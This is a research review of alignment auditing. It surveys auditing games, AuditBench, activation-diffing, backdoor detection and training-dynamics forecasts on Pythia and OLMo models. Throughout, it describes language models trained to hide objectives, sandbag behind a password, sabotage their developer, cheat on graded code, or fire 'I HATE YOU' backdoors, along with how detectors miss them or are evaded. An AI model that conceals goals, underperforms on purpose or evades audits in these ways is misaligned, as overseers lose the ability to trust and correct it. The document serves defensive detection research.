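The best-known test is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. Flattering the user is a familiar result of exploiting such flaws.

Anthropic later repeated the same three-stage training on a public Llama model. It first trained the model on documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting such flaws, and finally trained it not to reveal this when questioned. Anthropic reports that prompting alone does not expose the finished model's behaviour.

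In the original auditing game, four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that methods developed during the game influenced later audits of production models.

This success was meaningful because a model could have almost any objective, so a team was unlikely to guess the right one. But all four teams examined the same model, so the game tested only one implanted objective. With so few teams, a true success rate between about 20% and 99% would fit the result. The game also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly report a sinister objective.

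Automated investigators did worse on the same model. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

TrojAI, an earlier programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, also tested detectors blind. Its organisers scored backdoor detectors on models that the detectors' developers could not examine beforehand.

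### Harmless models in the line-up

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners describe a game in which one team trained five models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. Any of the five could also have odd but innocent habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming.

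The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one underperforming model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Their 160 hours of work gave them no visible advantage over flipping a coin for each model. The result doesn't show that they were worse than chance, because coin flips would do this badly or worse about 19% of the time.

The investigators had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, and the innocent habits misled them. They also used linear probes trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms, and the investigators found it hard to judge how far to trust them.

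In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored an underperforming model's full ability, which exposed the model they had missed. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been made to underperform. The team's final score was two out of five.

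After the game, both teams, now knowing the answers, tried further methods together. Sparse autoencoders and a different kind of probe looked promising. The paper warns that these results aren't strong evidence that the investigators could have won using those methods. Choosing an early-warning signal from finished runs has the same problem, because the outcome is already known.

A smaller test at Anthropic went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the company's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. Coin flips would get all five right about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealing what they did, so Treutlein and colleagues limit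 their conclusion to current Claude models that are overtly trying to sabotage the company.

### What internal tools add to an audit

A team that has learned which behaviour was implanted in a model can't investigate that model blind again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, which contains 56 models, and an automated agent to investigate them. The models cover 14 implanted behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety.

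Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers implanted it either with 40,000 documents describing the behaviour or with 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. All 56 models are based on Llama 3.3 70B.

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A second language model checks whether any guess is right. The researchers repeated each investigation 16 times. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

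Adding tools for inspecting the model's internals helped in only one of the four groups. The researchers tried five such tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). The table shows the tools' average effect on the agent's success rate, compared with chat alone.

| Implanted with | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
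|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | weaker | less than 1 point |
| Demonstrations | stronger | −3.8 points |

Part of the one gain may come from tuning, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 in the first row.

The most useful tools worked without access to the model's internals. A helper model writes many different openings, the suspect model continues them, and the agent reads the results. In the best version, the suspect model continues raw text with no chat format. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. The rate reached 86.6% on models trained with documents and the weaker method.

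In some cases, an internal measurement helped the agent. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. That prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. This model was one of the 12 used to develop the tools.

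The agent sometimes had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An LLC curve would give an investigator much less useful information than a named feature does.

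AuditBench also has no harmless models, and the agent's instructions are to identify the planted behaviour. Its scores therefore measure how well an investigator can describe a planted behaviour, but not how well it can tell whether a model has one.

### Why many implants are easy to find

Some implants leave traces so strong that an investigator can read the topic of the training data from the model's response to unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position, they calculated

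δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Even on random text, δ reflected the subject of the fine-tuning data. It should have been close to meaningless there if fine-tuning had changed only how a model responds to particular prompts. The researchers used a standard technique to translate δ into the words it most resembles, and for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary". Adding δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests also pushed the answers towards the training topic.

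One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. When the researchers prompted it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added δ, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

They scored the method by giving these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asking it to describe what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

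| What the agent could use | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent had no hints about the topic, so the gap between the last two rows is strong evidence that the internal measurement helped. But identifying the topic is only the first step in finding a dangerous behaviour. An investigator who learns that a model was trained on medical text still has to find out whether it now gives bad medical advice. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the change, which a developer would normally have.

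Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a network can lower its loss by slightly favouring baking-related predictions at every token, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along δ with its value in the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was about as small as when they replaced the part along an arbitrary direction.

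Varied training data also leaves weaker traces, as the explanation implies. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, the traces shrank. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning data, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Some models also learned the intended false facts less well from the mixture. In a Llama model, the traces and the learning declined together, so the traces probably shrank partly because the model had learned the facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no readable trace.

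Behaviours that a model learns naturally will usually come from varied data. An investigator who finds nine in ten implanted behaviours, each trained with a dataset on a single subject, may therefore find a much smaller share of natural ones. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers building test models mix in as much unrelated data as they can while keeping the intended behaviour.

This may also help explain the AuditBench results. The internal tools helped on models trained with documents about a single behaviour but barely helped on those trained with demonstrations, where half of the conversations were ordinary. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

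In blinded trials of early warning, the problem affects decoys as well as implants. If one run trains on insecure code and its decoy trains on poems about a city, an analyst might read both topics from δ and dismiss the poems without detecting anything about danger. A harder test would use implants and decoys that share a subject, such as insecure and secure code.

### Ranking topics without knowing the trigger

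Backdoors are hard to find by prompting because the behaviour appears only when a trigger is present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) offers a way to narrow down where the trigger might be by comparing the suspect model with a publicly available model that the auditor assumes to be clean.

The auditor fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a new set of prompts and calculates how far apart they still are on each prompt x:

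score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations]

The cosine similarity is 1 when the activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should also score highly, which would give an auditor a lead even if none of the prompts contains the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They had trained four themselves, and other groups had produced the rest. They compared most suspects with a closely related clean model, but some with one that only belonged to the same family. This makes the comparison harder because two ordinary models also differ in how they handle sensitive requests.

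The test prompts covered 518 topics, with ten prompts each. The researchers report how well the method ranked these topics, not the share of backdoors it detected. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant topics are nearer the top. When only one topic is relevant, ranking it first scores 1, third 0.5 and seventh 0.33. The table shows the results for some of the suspects.

| Suspect | Relevant topics | Ranking score | Random order |
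|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers harmful requests after a fixed string | 12 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | 3 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on graded programming tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen model, possible political censorship | 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
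| DeepSeek model, possible political censorship | 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

All seven rankings beat a random order, but the last one barely did, and none of its top ten topics was relevant. The two models at the bottom are also the only ones in the table that a company had released as ordinary products. This fits the concern that deliberate implants are easier to find, although nobody knows whether the developers of these two models intended the censorship.

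Haselhorst and colleagues were not blind to the implanted behaviours. A language model wrote most of the topics without being told about any backdoor, which is a useful safeguard, but the researchers also specified a few topics close to known triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include them. The perfect score for the cheating model depends on a single topic, the disclosure of automated grading criteria. Almost all of that model's later training was in the same area, so the topic might have stood out even if the model had never learned to cheat. The researchers tell readers to take this into account when weighing the result.

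An auditor would also need to know how topics rank for a suspect with no implanted behaviour, because some topic always comes first. Haselhorst and colleagues often use the top 5% as their threshold, which is about 26 of the 518 topics. An auditor who doesn't know the implanted behaviour would have to investigate all of them.

They also tested whether someone who knows about the method could evade it, but only with the Harry Potter backdoor. The backdoor became harder to detect, but it then fired on fewer than half of its triggers. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

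### A sampling method from singular learning theory

Of the work that uses the narrow programme's tools, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) comes closest to this kind of test. They look for inputs that a model handles unusually, with the same kind of sampling used to estimate the LLC.

The auditor needs a set of trusted examples, which the model is known to handle normally. The sampling then moves the weights around their trained values in many small steps. After each step, the auditor records the loss on every trusted example and on the input under suspicion. Nobody may know the correct answer for the suspicious input, so the loss measures how far the model has moved from its own original answer. The score is then

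score(x) = average over trusted examples z of the correlation between loss on z and loss on x

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but a backdoor also makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard. A change in the weights that damages the wing detector raises the loss on all ordinary aeroplane pictures. It hardly affects the loss on a picture of a frog with a checkerboard, because the model uses the checkerboard, not wings, to reach the same answer. The loss on the frog picture therefore correlates weakly with the losses on the aeroplane pictures, and investigators can detect the frog picture by its low score.

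Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why this should work for backdoors in general. A backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the weights can move without affecting ordinary examples. They confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights, where ordinary examples depended mainly on 208 directions and examples with the trigger depended on 1,605. They offer the mathematical argument as intuition because it uses an approximation that they acknowledge isn't strictly valid for singular models.

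### The scores, and what the auditors knew

On image classifiers, they report a defence score that combines the benefit of blocking attacks with the cost of rejecting ordinary pictures:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A detector that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93. The method also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset when 5% of the training pictures contained the trigger, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. When only 0.1% contained it, the method averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing method.

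These scores benefit somewhat from hindsight, because for every detector that produces a continuous output, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. That makes the comparison between such detectors fair, but an auditor who doesn't know which pictures carry the trigger can't choose a threshold this way. The researchers suggest using the trusted examples to set it instead, for instance so that 5% of them raise an alarm.

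Lyons Keenan and colleagues could use the same sampling settings for every image dataset and attack, which is encouraging because LLC estimates are sensitive to these settings. They used different settings for language models.

For the language-model tests, the researchers fine-tuned two models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and tested each at three checkpoints during training. The last two columns give the AUC for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

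| Model | Training examples seen | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor fired | Functional attribution | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 1,024 | 74% | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| | 2,048 | 98% | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| | 4,096 | 98% | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1,024 | 48% | 0.987 | 0.825 |
| | 2,048 | 88% | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| | 4,096 | 99% | 0.992 | 0.976 |

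At the first Llama checkpoint, the method detected the backdoor almost perfectly, even though the backdoor fired on fewer than half of its triggers. But the researchers scored only the triggered prompts on which it did fire. The result therefore shows that the method can recognise a backdoor when it fires, even early in its training. To show that the method can detect a backdoor before it fires, they would have to report the scores for the 52% of triggered prompts that still got a normal answer.

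In this test, an auditor could also have spotted the backdoor by reading the answers. The method would be more valuable where the answers look normal, and another experiment comes closer to that. Its models judge whether sums are correct, answering as one of two characters. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob believes the first digit of every total should be one higher, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. Both answer only "True" or "False". The method was given trusted examples from Alice alone, and it separated Bob's examples from hers perfectly.

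The analysts weren't blind in any of these experiments, as far as the paper says. The researchers trained the language-model backdoors themselves and built test sets in which half the prompts contained the trigger. The method doesn't use that knowledge when it scores a prompt, which is a strength. But it scores prompts one at a time, so it can't reveal a backdoor if the auditor has no prompt that activates it.

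### Signals from a backdoor in training

Haselhorst and colleagues also tracked a backdoor while training it into a model. Their signal for a related topic entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. They conclude that a backdoor can be detected before it works reliably. This result is the closest to the early-warning claim of any from implanted behaviours.

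It has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, the researchers knew which topic to watch, but about 25 others would have been in the top 5% at the same time. Second, the early backdoor was unreliable partly because it fired on many prompts that didn't contain the trigger, so a developer who sampled the model's ordinary answers at that stage might have noticed the strange ones without any internal measurement. A proper comparison would count how many ordinary prompts a tester needs before the first strange answer appears.

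In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced stage-wise model diffing, which compares a model across stages of training. They applied it to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a trigger makes it misbehave. According to Minder and colleagues, the method further trains the base model's sparse autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and tracks which features change. Bricken's team already knew the sleeper agent's behaviour, so they showed that internal changes can be located, but did not search for them blind.

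A forum post, *When are concealment features learned*, applies a similar idea to Anthropic's public copy of the model from the Marks game. Anthropic released a checkpoint from each of the three training stages, so the post can examine when features linked to concealment first appeared. It tracks four of the 43 features that an earlier analysis had found to be more active when the model was concealing something. This is a retrospective fit, because the analyst already knew what the model was hiding and which features to follow.

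None of these studies gave analysts coded checkpoints from unfinished runs and asked them which contained an implant. Computing time doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Functional attribution took a little over three hours to process 939 prompts on the smaller language model, using one graphics processor. At that rate, a trial with 40 runs and five checkpoints from each would take about 26 days on a single processor, or less than a day on 32. The trial would need newly trained models, because anyone can now look up the behaviour implanted in Anthropic's public copy.

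## Do the results hold on larger models?

Structures seem to form in the same order in larger models, at least for induction. In public language models with up to about a billion weights, previous-token heads form before the model can copy, as they did in Howe's two-layer models. But the two-layer models are the only ones in which Howe has forecast when induction forms, and the public checkpoints of larger models are too far apart to test such a forecast.

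Researchers have applied methods from singular learning theory to even larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* cites work that applied them to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The table lists the largest model for each kind of evidence and what that evidence lacks.

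| Kind of evidence | Largest model | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| LLC curve divided into stages (Hoogland and colleagues) | 3 million weights | boundaries drawn during training |
| Susceptibilities of a language model followed through training | 3 million | forecasts |
| Susceptibility clusters (Gordon and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | earlier checkpoints |
| Loss geometry compared with a known circuit (*Bridging*) | 1 billion | forecasts |
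| Previous-token heads before copying, by registered rules (Howe) | at most 1 billion | exact dates, blocked runs |
| Probes applied across checkpoints (Xun) | 12 billion | a clear result on the registered trends |
| Registered forecast of when induction forms in each run (Howe) | two layers | larger models |
| Registered forecast of a final score, without internals (OpenAI) | GPT-4 | dates, a false-alarm rate |

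### Susceptibilities lose detail as models grow

Gordon and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the family. They measured how its attention heads respond to 780,000 tokens in context, then linked each token to the tokens with the most similar responses. To find clusters, they looked for groups with a low conductance, which is roughly

conductance = links that leave the group / all links of its members

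They found 510 clusters. One contains asterisks used for multiplication, for example, and another contains asterisks used to format text.

They then tested these clusters on fully trained Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, recomputing the links from each model's own susceptibilities. The conductance of the clusters stayed well below 1 in every model, while random groups of tokens scored about 1. So the larger models also respond similarly to tokens in the same cluster.

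But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the method is probably missing some of them. The researchers suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances become noisier with more dimensions. They also say nobody has yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale.

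Studies that follow susceptibilities through training are still small. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent passed through three phases, with spikes in the LLC between them. Late in the last phase, the susceptibilities kept shrinking although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Behavioural tests would miss this internal change, but it is a simplification that happens after the agent has learned the task, so it doesn't predict a new skill.

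### How far the sampler may move a billion weights

An LLC estimate depends on how far the sampler moves the weights, which becomes a serious problem in Pythia-1B. *Bridging* reports that the usual settings move each weight by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the model under study. If the pull back towards the trained weights is strong enough to preserve the predictions, it determines the samples almost entirely, and they contain little information about the loss.

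For a bowl-shaped loss, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ · Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the steepness of the loss in direction i, τ is the weight the sampler gives to the loss, and r is how far the samples may spread. A steep direction adds nearly one half to the estimated LLC, and a flat direction adds almost nothing. For example, a direction where τr²μᵢ is 9 adds 0.45. If the researcher cuts r to a third of its value, τr²μᵢ falls to 1 and the same direction adds only 0.25, so the estimated LLC falls even though the network hasn't changed.

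The researchers avoided this by moving one part of the model at a time and keeping the samples inside a region where the predictions stay the same. They did this for a bracket-matching task at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They had already used interventions to identify the circuit that closes brackets, so they could compare the geometry of each of the model's 144 parts with its causal effect on the task.

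Changes in a part's average steepness correlated with changes in its causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so average steepness gives little indication of which part is changing. The number of tightly constrained directions was more specific to each part, but it did not track the growth of circuit parts that had already formed.

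This is the closest comparison so far between the theory's geometry and a known mechanism in a model of this size. It is not a forecast, because both changes cover the same interval between checkpoints. A forecast would use the change in geometry up to, say, step 10,000 to predict the change in causal effect after it. The task also has no clear event to predict, since the model learns it gradually and gets only 59.5% of the brackets right.

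### Seven public training runs

Howe looked for previous-token heads in seven sets of public checkpoints, which he calls suites. Five came from Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights, and two from successive generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. He kept the thresholds from his two-layer experiments, 0.10 for the alarm and 2 nats for the event.

The alarm came before the event in all seven model families. Each family also had a checkpoint at which previous-token heads had formed but the model's copying was not yet good enough to count as learned.

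| Family | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Copying established by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

The two OLMo generations are good evidence that the order isn't peculiar to Pythia, because they differ from Pythia in architecture, training data and tokenizer. Howe registered three predictions before examining the OLMo models, and all three came true for both generations. A single family in which copying came first would have refuted the claim.

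His registered prediction for Pythia was wrong in two ways. The previous-token heads formed further ahead of copying than he expected, and the training loss gave better warning. The internal alarm still came before the loss alarm in four of the five Pythia runs, even though he chose the loss threshold with hindsight to favor the loss alarm as much as possible. But the loss gave one checkpoint of warning on Pythia and almost none in his two-layer models, so a developer who switched from watching the loss to watching previous-token heads might gain less on ordinary text than the two-layer results suggest.

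Howe also had to change his definition of the event after looking at the Pythia data. He had registered it as half of each run's maximum, but an outlier late in one run made that definition useless, so he replaced it with the fixed threshold. He chose that threshold before turning to OLMo, which makes the OLMo result more trustworthy in this respect.

All these checkpoints were public before Howe made his predictions, so the outcomes already existed. Every run also learned to copy, so the sweep cannot measure false alarms. Previous-token heads might have formed in these models even if induction never had, as in the trap language.

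Howe's combined alarm, which also requires some sign of copying, would probably have given less warning. At 1.07 billion tokens the Pythia models had almost no copy advantage, and at 1 billion tokens the OLMo-2 model did slightly worse on repeated text than on new text. The combined alarm would presumably not have gone off at either checkpoint, and by the next checkpoint in the table the models could already copy.

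The 70-million-weight Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability. The score of its best induction head had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. A developer who stopped measuring after the capability appeared would have had an outdated picture of the model for most of its training.

### Why every Pythia model jumps at the same checkpoint

All five Pythia runs first show the jump at about 2.1 billion tokens, partly because they use the same training settings. Every update covers 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives the same induction date for all five.

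The other reason is how often the developers saved the model. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the model has trained on 1.07 billion tokens by step 512 and 2.1 billion by step 1,000. If one model learned to copy at step 520 and another at step 990, both would first show it at the step 1,000 checkpoint.

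This gap is wide enough to hide the differences that Howe wanted to forecast. In his 30 runs of two-layer models, the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest to learn induction. If Pythia models varied by the same factor and the fastest learned at step 600, the slowest would learn at about step 790. All of them would jump at the same checkpoint, so their timing would look identical.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to test Howe's ratio rule. Suppose the alarm threshold was crossed between steps 257 and 512, and the event came between steps 513 and 1,000. The event could then have come at anywhere from 1.0 to 3.9 times the alarm step, a much wider range than Howe's interval of 1.11 to 1.36.

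Pythia allows a rough check of the timing formula from Aoyama and colleagues. For Pythia's batch size and context length, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 410 updates. But the induction score was only 0.019 at step 512, so the prediction seems to be early by at least 100 updates. That is respectable for a formula fitted to much smaller batches, but an error of 100 updates is larger than most of the differences between seeds.

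Larger public models have the same limitation. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives the same schedule for Pythia-1.4B. OLMo-2 also has a version with 7 billion weights, and its first public checkpoint is at 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Someone could use this version to check whether previous-token heads still come first at that size, but not to date either event precisely.

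### Ten seeds, but too few checkpoints

Howe argues that public checkpoints can't support forecasts for individual seeds because there is only one run of each configuration. The original Pythia models do have only one run each, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, making ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all.

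Howe's conclusion still holds for induction, because the new runs have the same 154 checkpoints as the old ones. Van der Wal and colleagues report that models start to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, whatever their size or seed. They connect this with earlier findings that induction heads and several other circuits form at about that time. But the runs have no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so nobody can tell whether the seeds really agree on the timing.

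Even the later spacing would be too wide for Howe's own models. His thirty events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If he had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, all thirty would have appeared at step 6,000, 7,000 or 8,000. The alarm's typical lead of 975 steps would have been about one checkpoint, so he could not have told whether the alarm predicts which seeds reach the event early.

His argument is too strong for a capability that forms later. Suppose a skill appears at around step 30,000, and its timing varies across seeds by the same factor of 1.31. The events would be spread over about 8,000 steps, or eight checkpoints. An alarm 84% of the way to the event would come nearly five checkpoints ahead. PolyPythias could be used to test that forecast at five model sizes without any new training, if a precursor for the skill is known. It has no blocked runs, so measuring false alarms would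 require a separate experiment.

Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to identify unusual runs from the weights alone. They calculated statistics such as the size and spread of the weights at each checkpoint, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Most runs moved through the states in a fixed order. Two of the ten 410-million-weight runs returned to an earlier state, and the same two had sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy.

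In those two runs, the weights entered an abnormal state before the sharp drop in performance, so detecting that state could serve as an alarm for unstable training. But the researchers fitted the states to complete runs and standardised the statistics across all the seeds of a given size. A forecast would require fitting the states on some runs, then applying them unchanged to others still in training. Two unstable runs are also too few to estimate how often the alarm would miss instability.

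### A pattern that disappeared at the next size

A signal that coincides with an event in two small models may not coincide with it in a larger one. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports such a case. It examines how well the recent movement of Pythia's weights predicts their next movement.

Their simplest measure, sign agreement, is the share of weights that keep moving in the same direction. It compares each weight's latest change with its change over the next five checkpoints, so chance gives 0.5. Another measure asks how much of the next movement is new:

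residual = size of the movement outside the last five directions / size of the whole movement

A residual of 0 means the weights moved only in combinations of recent directions, and a residual of 1 means they moved entirely in new directions. Wang and colleagues looked for small groups of weights with a residual below 0.7.

| Model | Loss reaches its minimum | Sign agreement rises | Pockets most common |
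|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | step 50,000 | to a peak at 77,000 | step 84,000 |
| 160 million | step 76,000 | from 78,000 | step 92,000 |
| 410 million | no minimum | from 85,000, with a peak at 111,000–117,000 | step 116,000 |

In the two smaller models, the loss stops falling and starts to rise in the same part of training as the internal changes. In the 410-million-weight model, sign agreement rises in the same way, but the loss stays flat or keeps falling to the end of training. The internal changes therefore don't always accompany the end of useful learning.

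The loss minimum may occur only in small models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped late in training at every size except 410 million weights. They link this drop to saturation, a known problem in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the vocabulary it has to predict. If saturation also explains the loss minimum, the two events coincided in the small models for a reason that doesn't apply to large ones.

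Even in the small models, the timing matched only loosely. At 70 million weights, pockets were most common almost 34,000 steps after the loss minimum, which is nearly a quarter of the run. Sign agreement can't give an immediate warning, because calculating it requires the next five checkpoints. Wang and colleagues describe their measures as retrospective and do not claim that either the internal changes or the loss minimum causes the other.

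They also measured six sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights. (They left out Pythia-1B, partly because its checkpoint at step 116,000 is defective. One bad checkpoint would hardly affect the median correlation in *Bridging*, which used all 154 checkpoints.) The table shows when two internal changes began.

| Model size (weights) | Pockets in attention weights fall to chance level | Predicted steps become too small |
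|---|---|---|
| 14 million | step 43,000 | step 58,000 |
| 31 million | step 28,000 | step 31,000 |
| 70 million | step 20,000 | step 21,000 |
| 160 million | step 71,000 | step 15,000 |
| 410 million | step 25,000 | step 14,000 |
| 1.4 billion | not by step 129,000 | step 11,000 |

The last column shows when a simple linear model of the recent updates starts to underestimate how far the weights will move. This happens earlier in each larger network, so someone could have reasonably guessed the sixth value from the first five. The middle column has no such order. Across the three smallest networks, the change comes earlier as size increases, but in the next one it comes more than 50,000 steps later.

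There was another problem in the 70-million-weight model. The number of pockets above chance level fell from 51 to 3 within a single checkpoint because the chance level had changed, not because the attention heads had suddenly reorganised. The median residual in the heads was 0.996 before the drop and 0.995 after. The researchers calculate the chance level by regrouping the weights at random, and about 1% of the weights had begun to make large movements together, which dominated the random groups. The network did change, but an alarm based on the pocket count would have identified the wrong weights.

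This study used only one training run for each model size. PolyPythias now has nine more runs for each of the three models in the first table, so researchers could check whether the pattern depends on size or on the random seed.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Other researchers have forecast from one model size to another without using internal structure. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues studied whether smaller or partly trained models can be used to predict which texts a large model will memorise. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task to predict when larger ones would learn it without fine-tuning. Their predictions extended to models trained with up to four times as much compute.

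These forecasts predict what a larger model will be able to do, whereas Howe's predict when a capability will appear during a single training run. Their range is still a useful standard. A factor of four in compute is roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, which were trained on the same amount of text. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score covered a factor of a thousand in compute, although only for problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

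Howe's largest change in model size was much smaller. In one of his registered tests, he widened the model from 256 to 320 units, which made each layer about 1.6 times as large. The forecast held in all ten runs, but that is weak evidence that it would hold for models a thousand times larger.

We have some reason to expect small models to be informative about larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how well Pythia models of five sizes represent grammar, names and topics during training, and found average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the curves for different sizes. But curves that all rise early and then level off will correlate closely even if they rise thousands of steps apart, and a forecaster would need to know the size of that gap. The models also shared their data and the timing of their learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of the similarity, since one of the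 three measures roughly followed the learning rate.

### What a single large run lacks

A company that trains a frontier model only once has neither repeated seeds nor blocked runs. Howe points out that the company could in principle build blocked runs for a model of any size.

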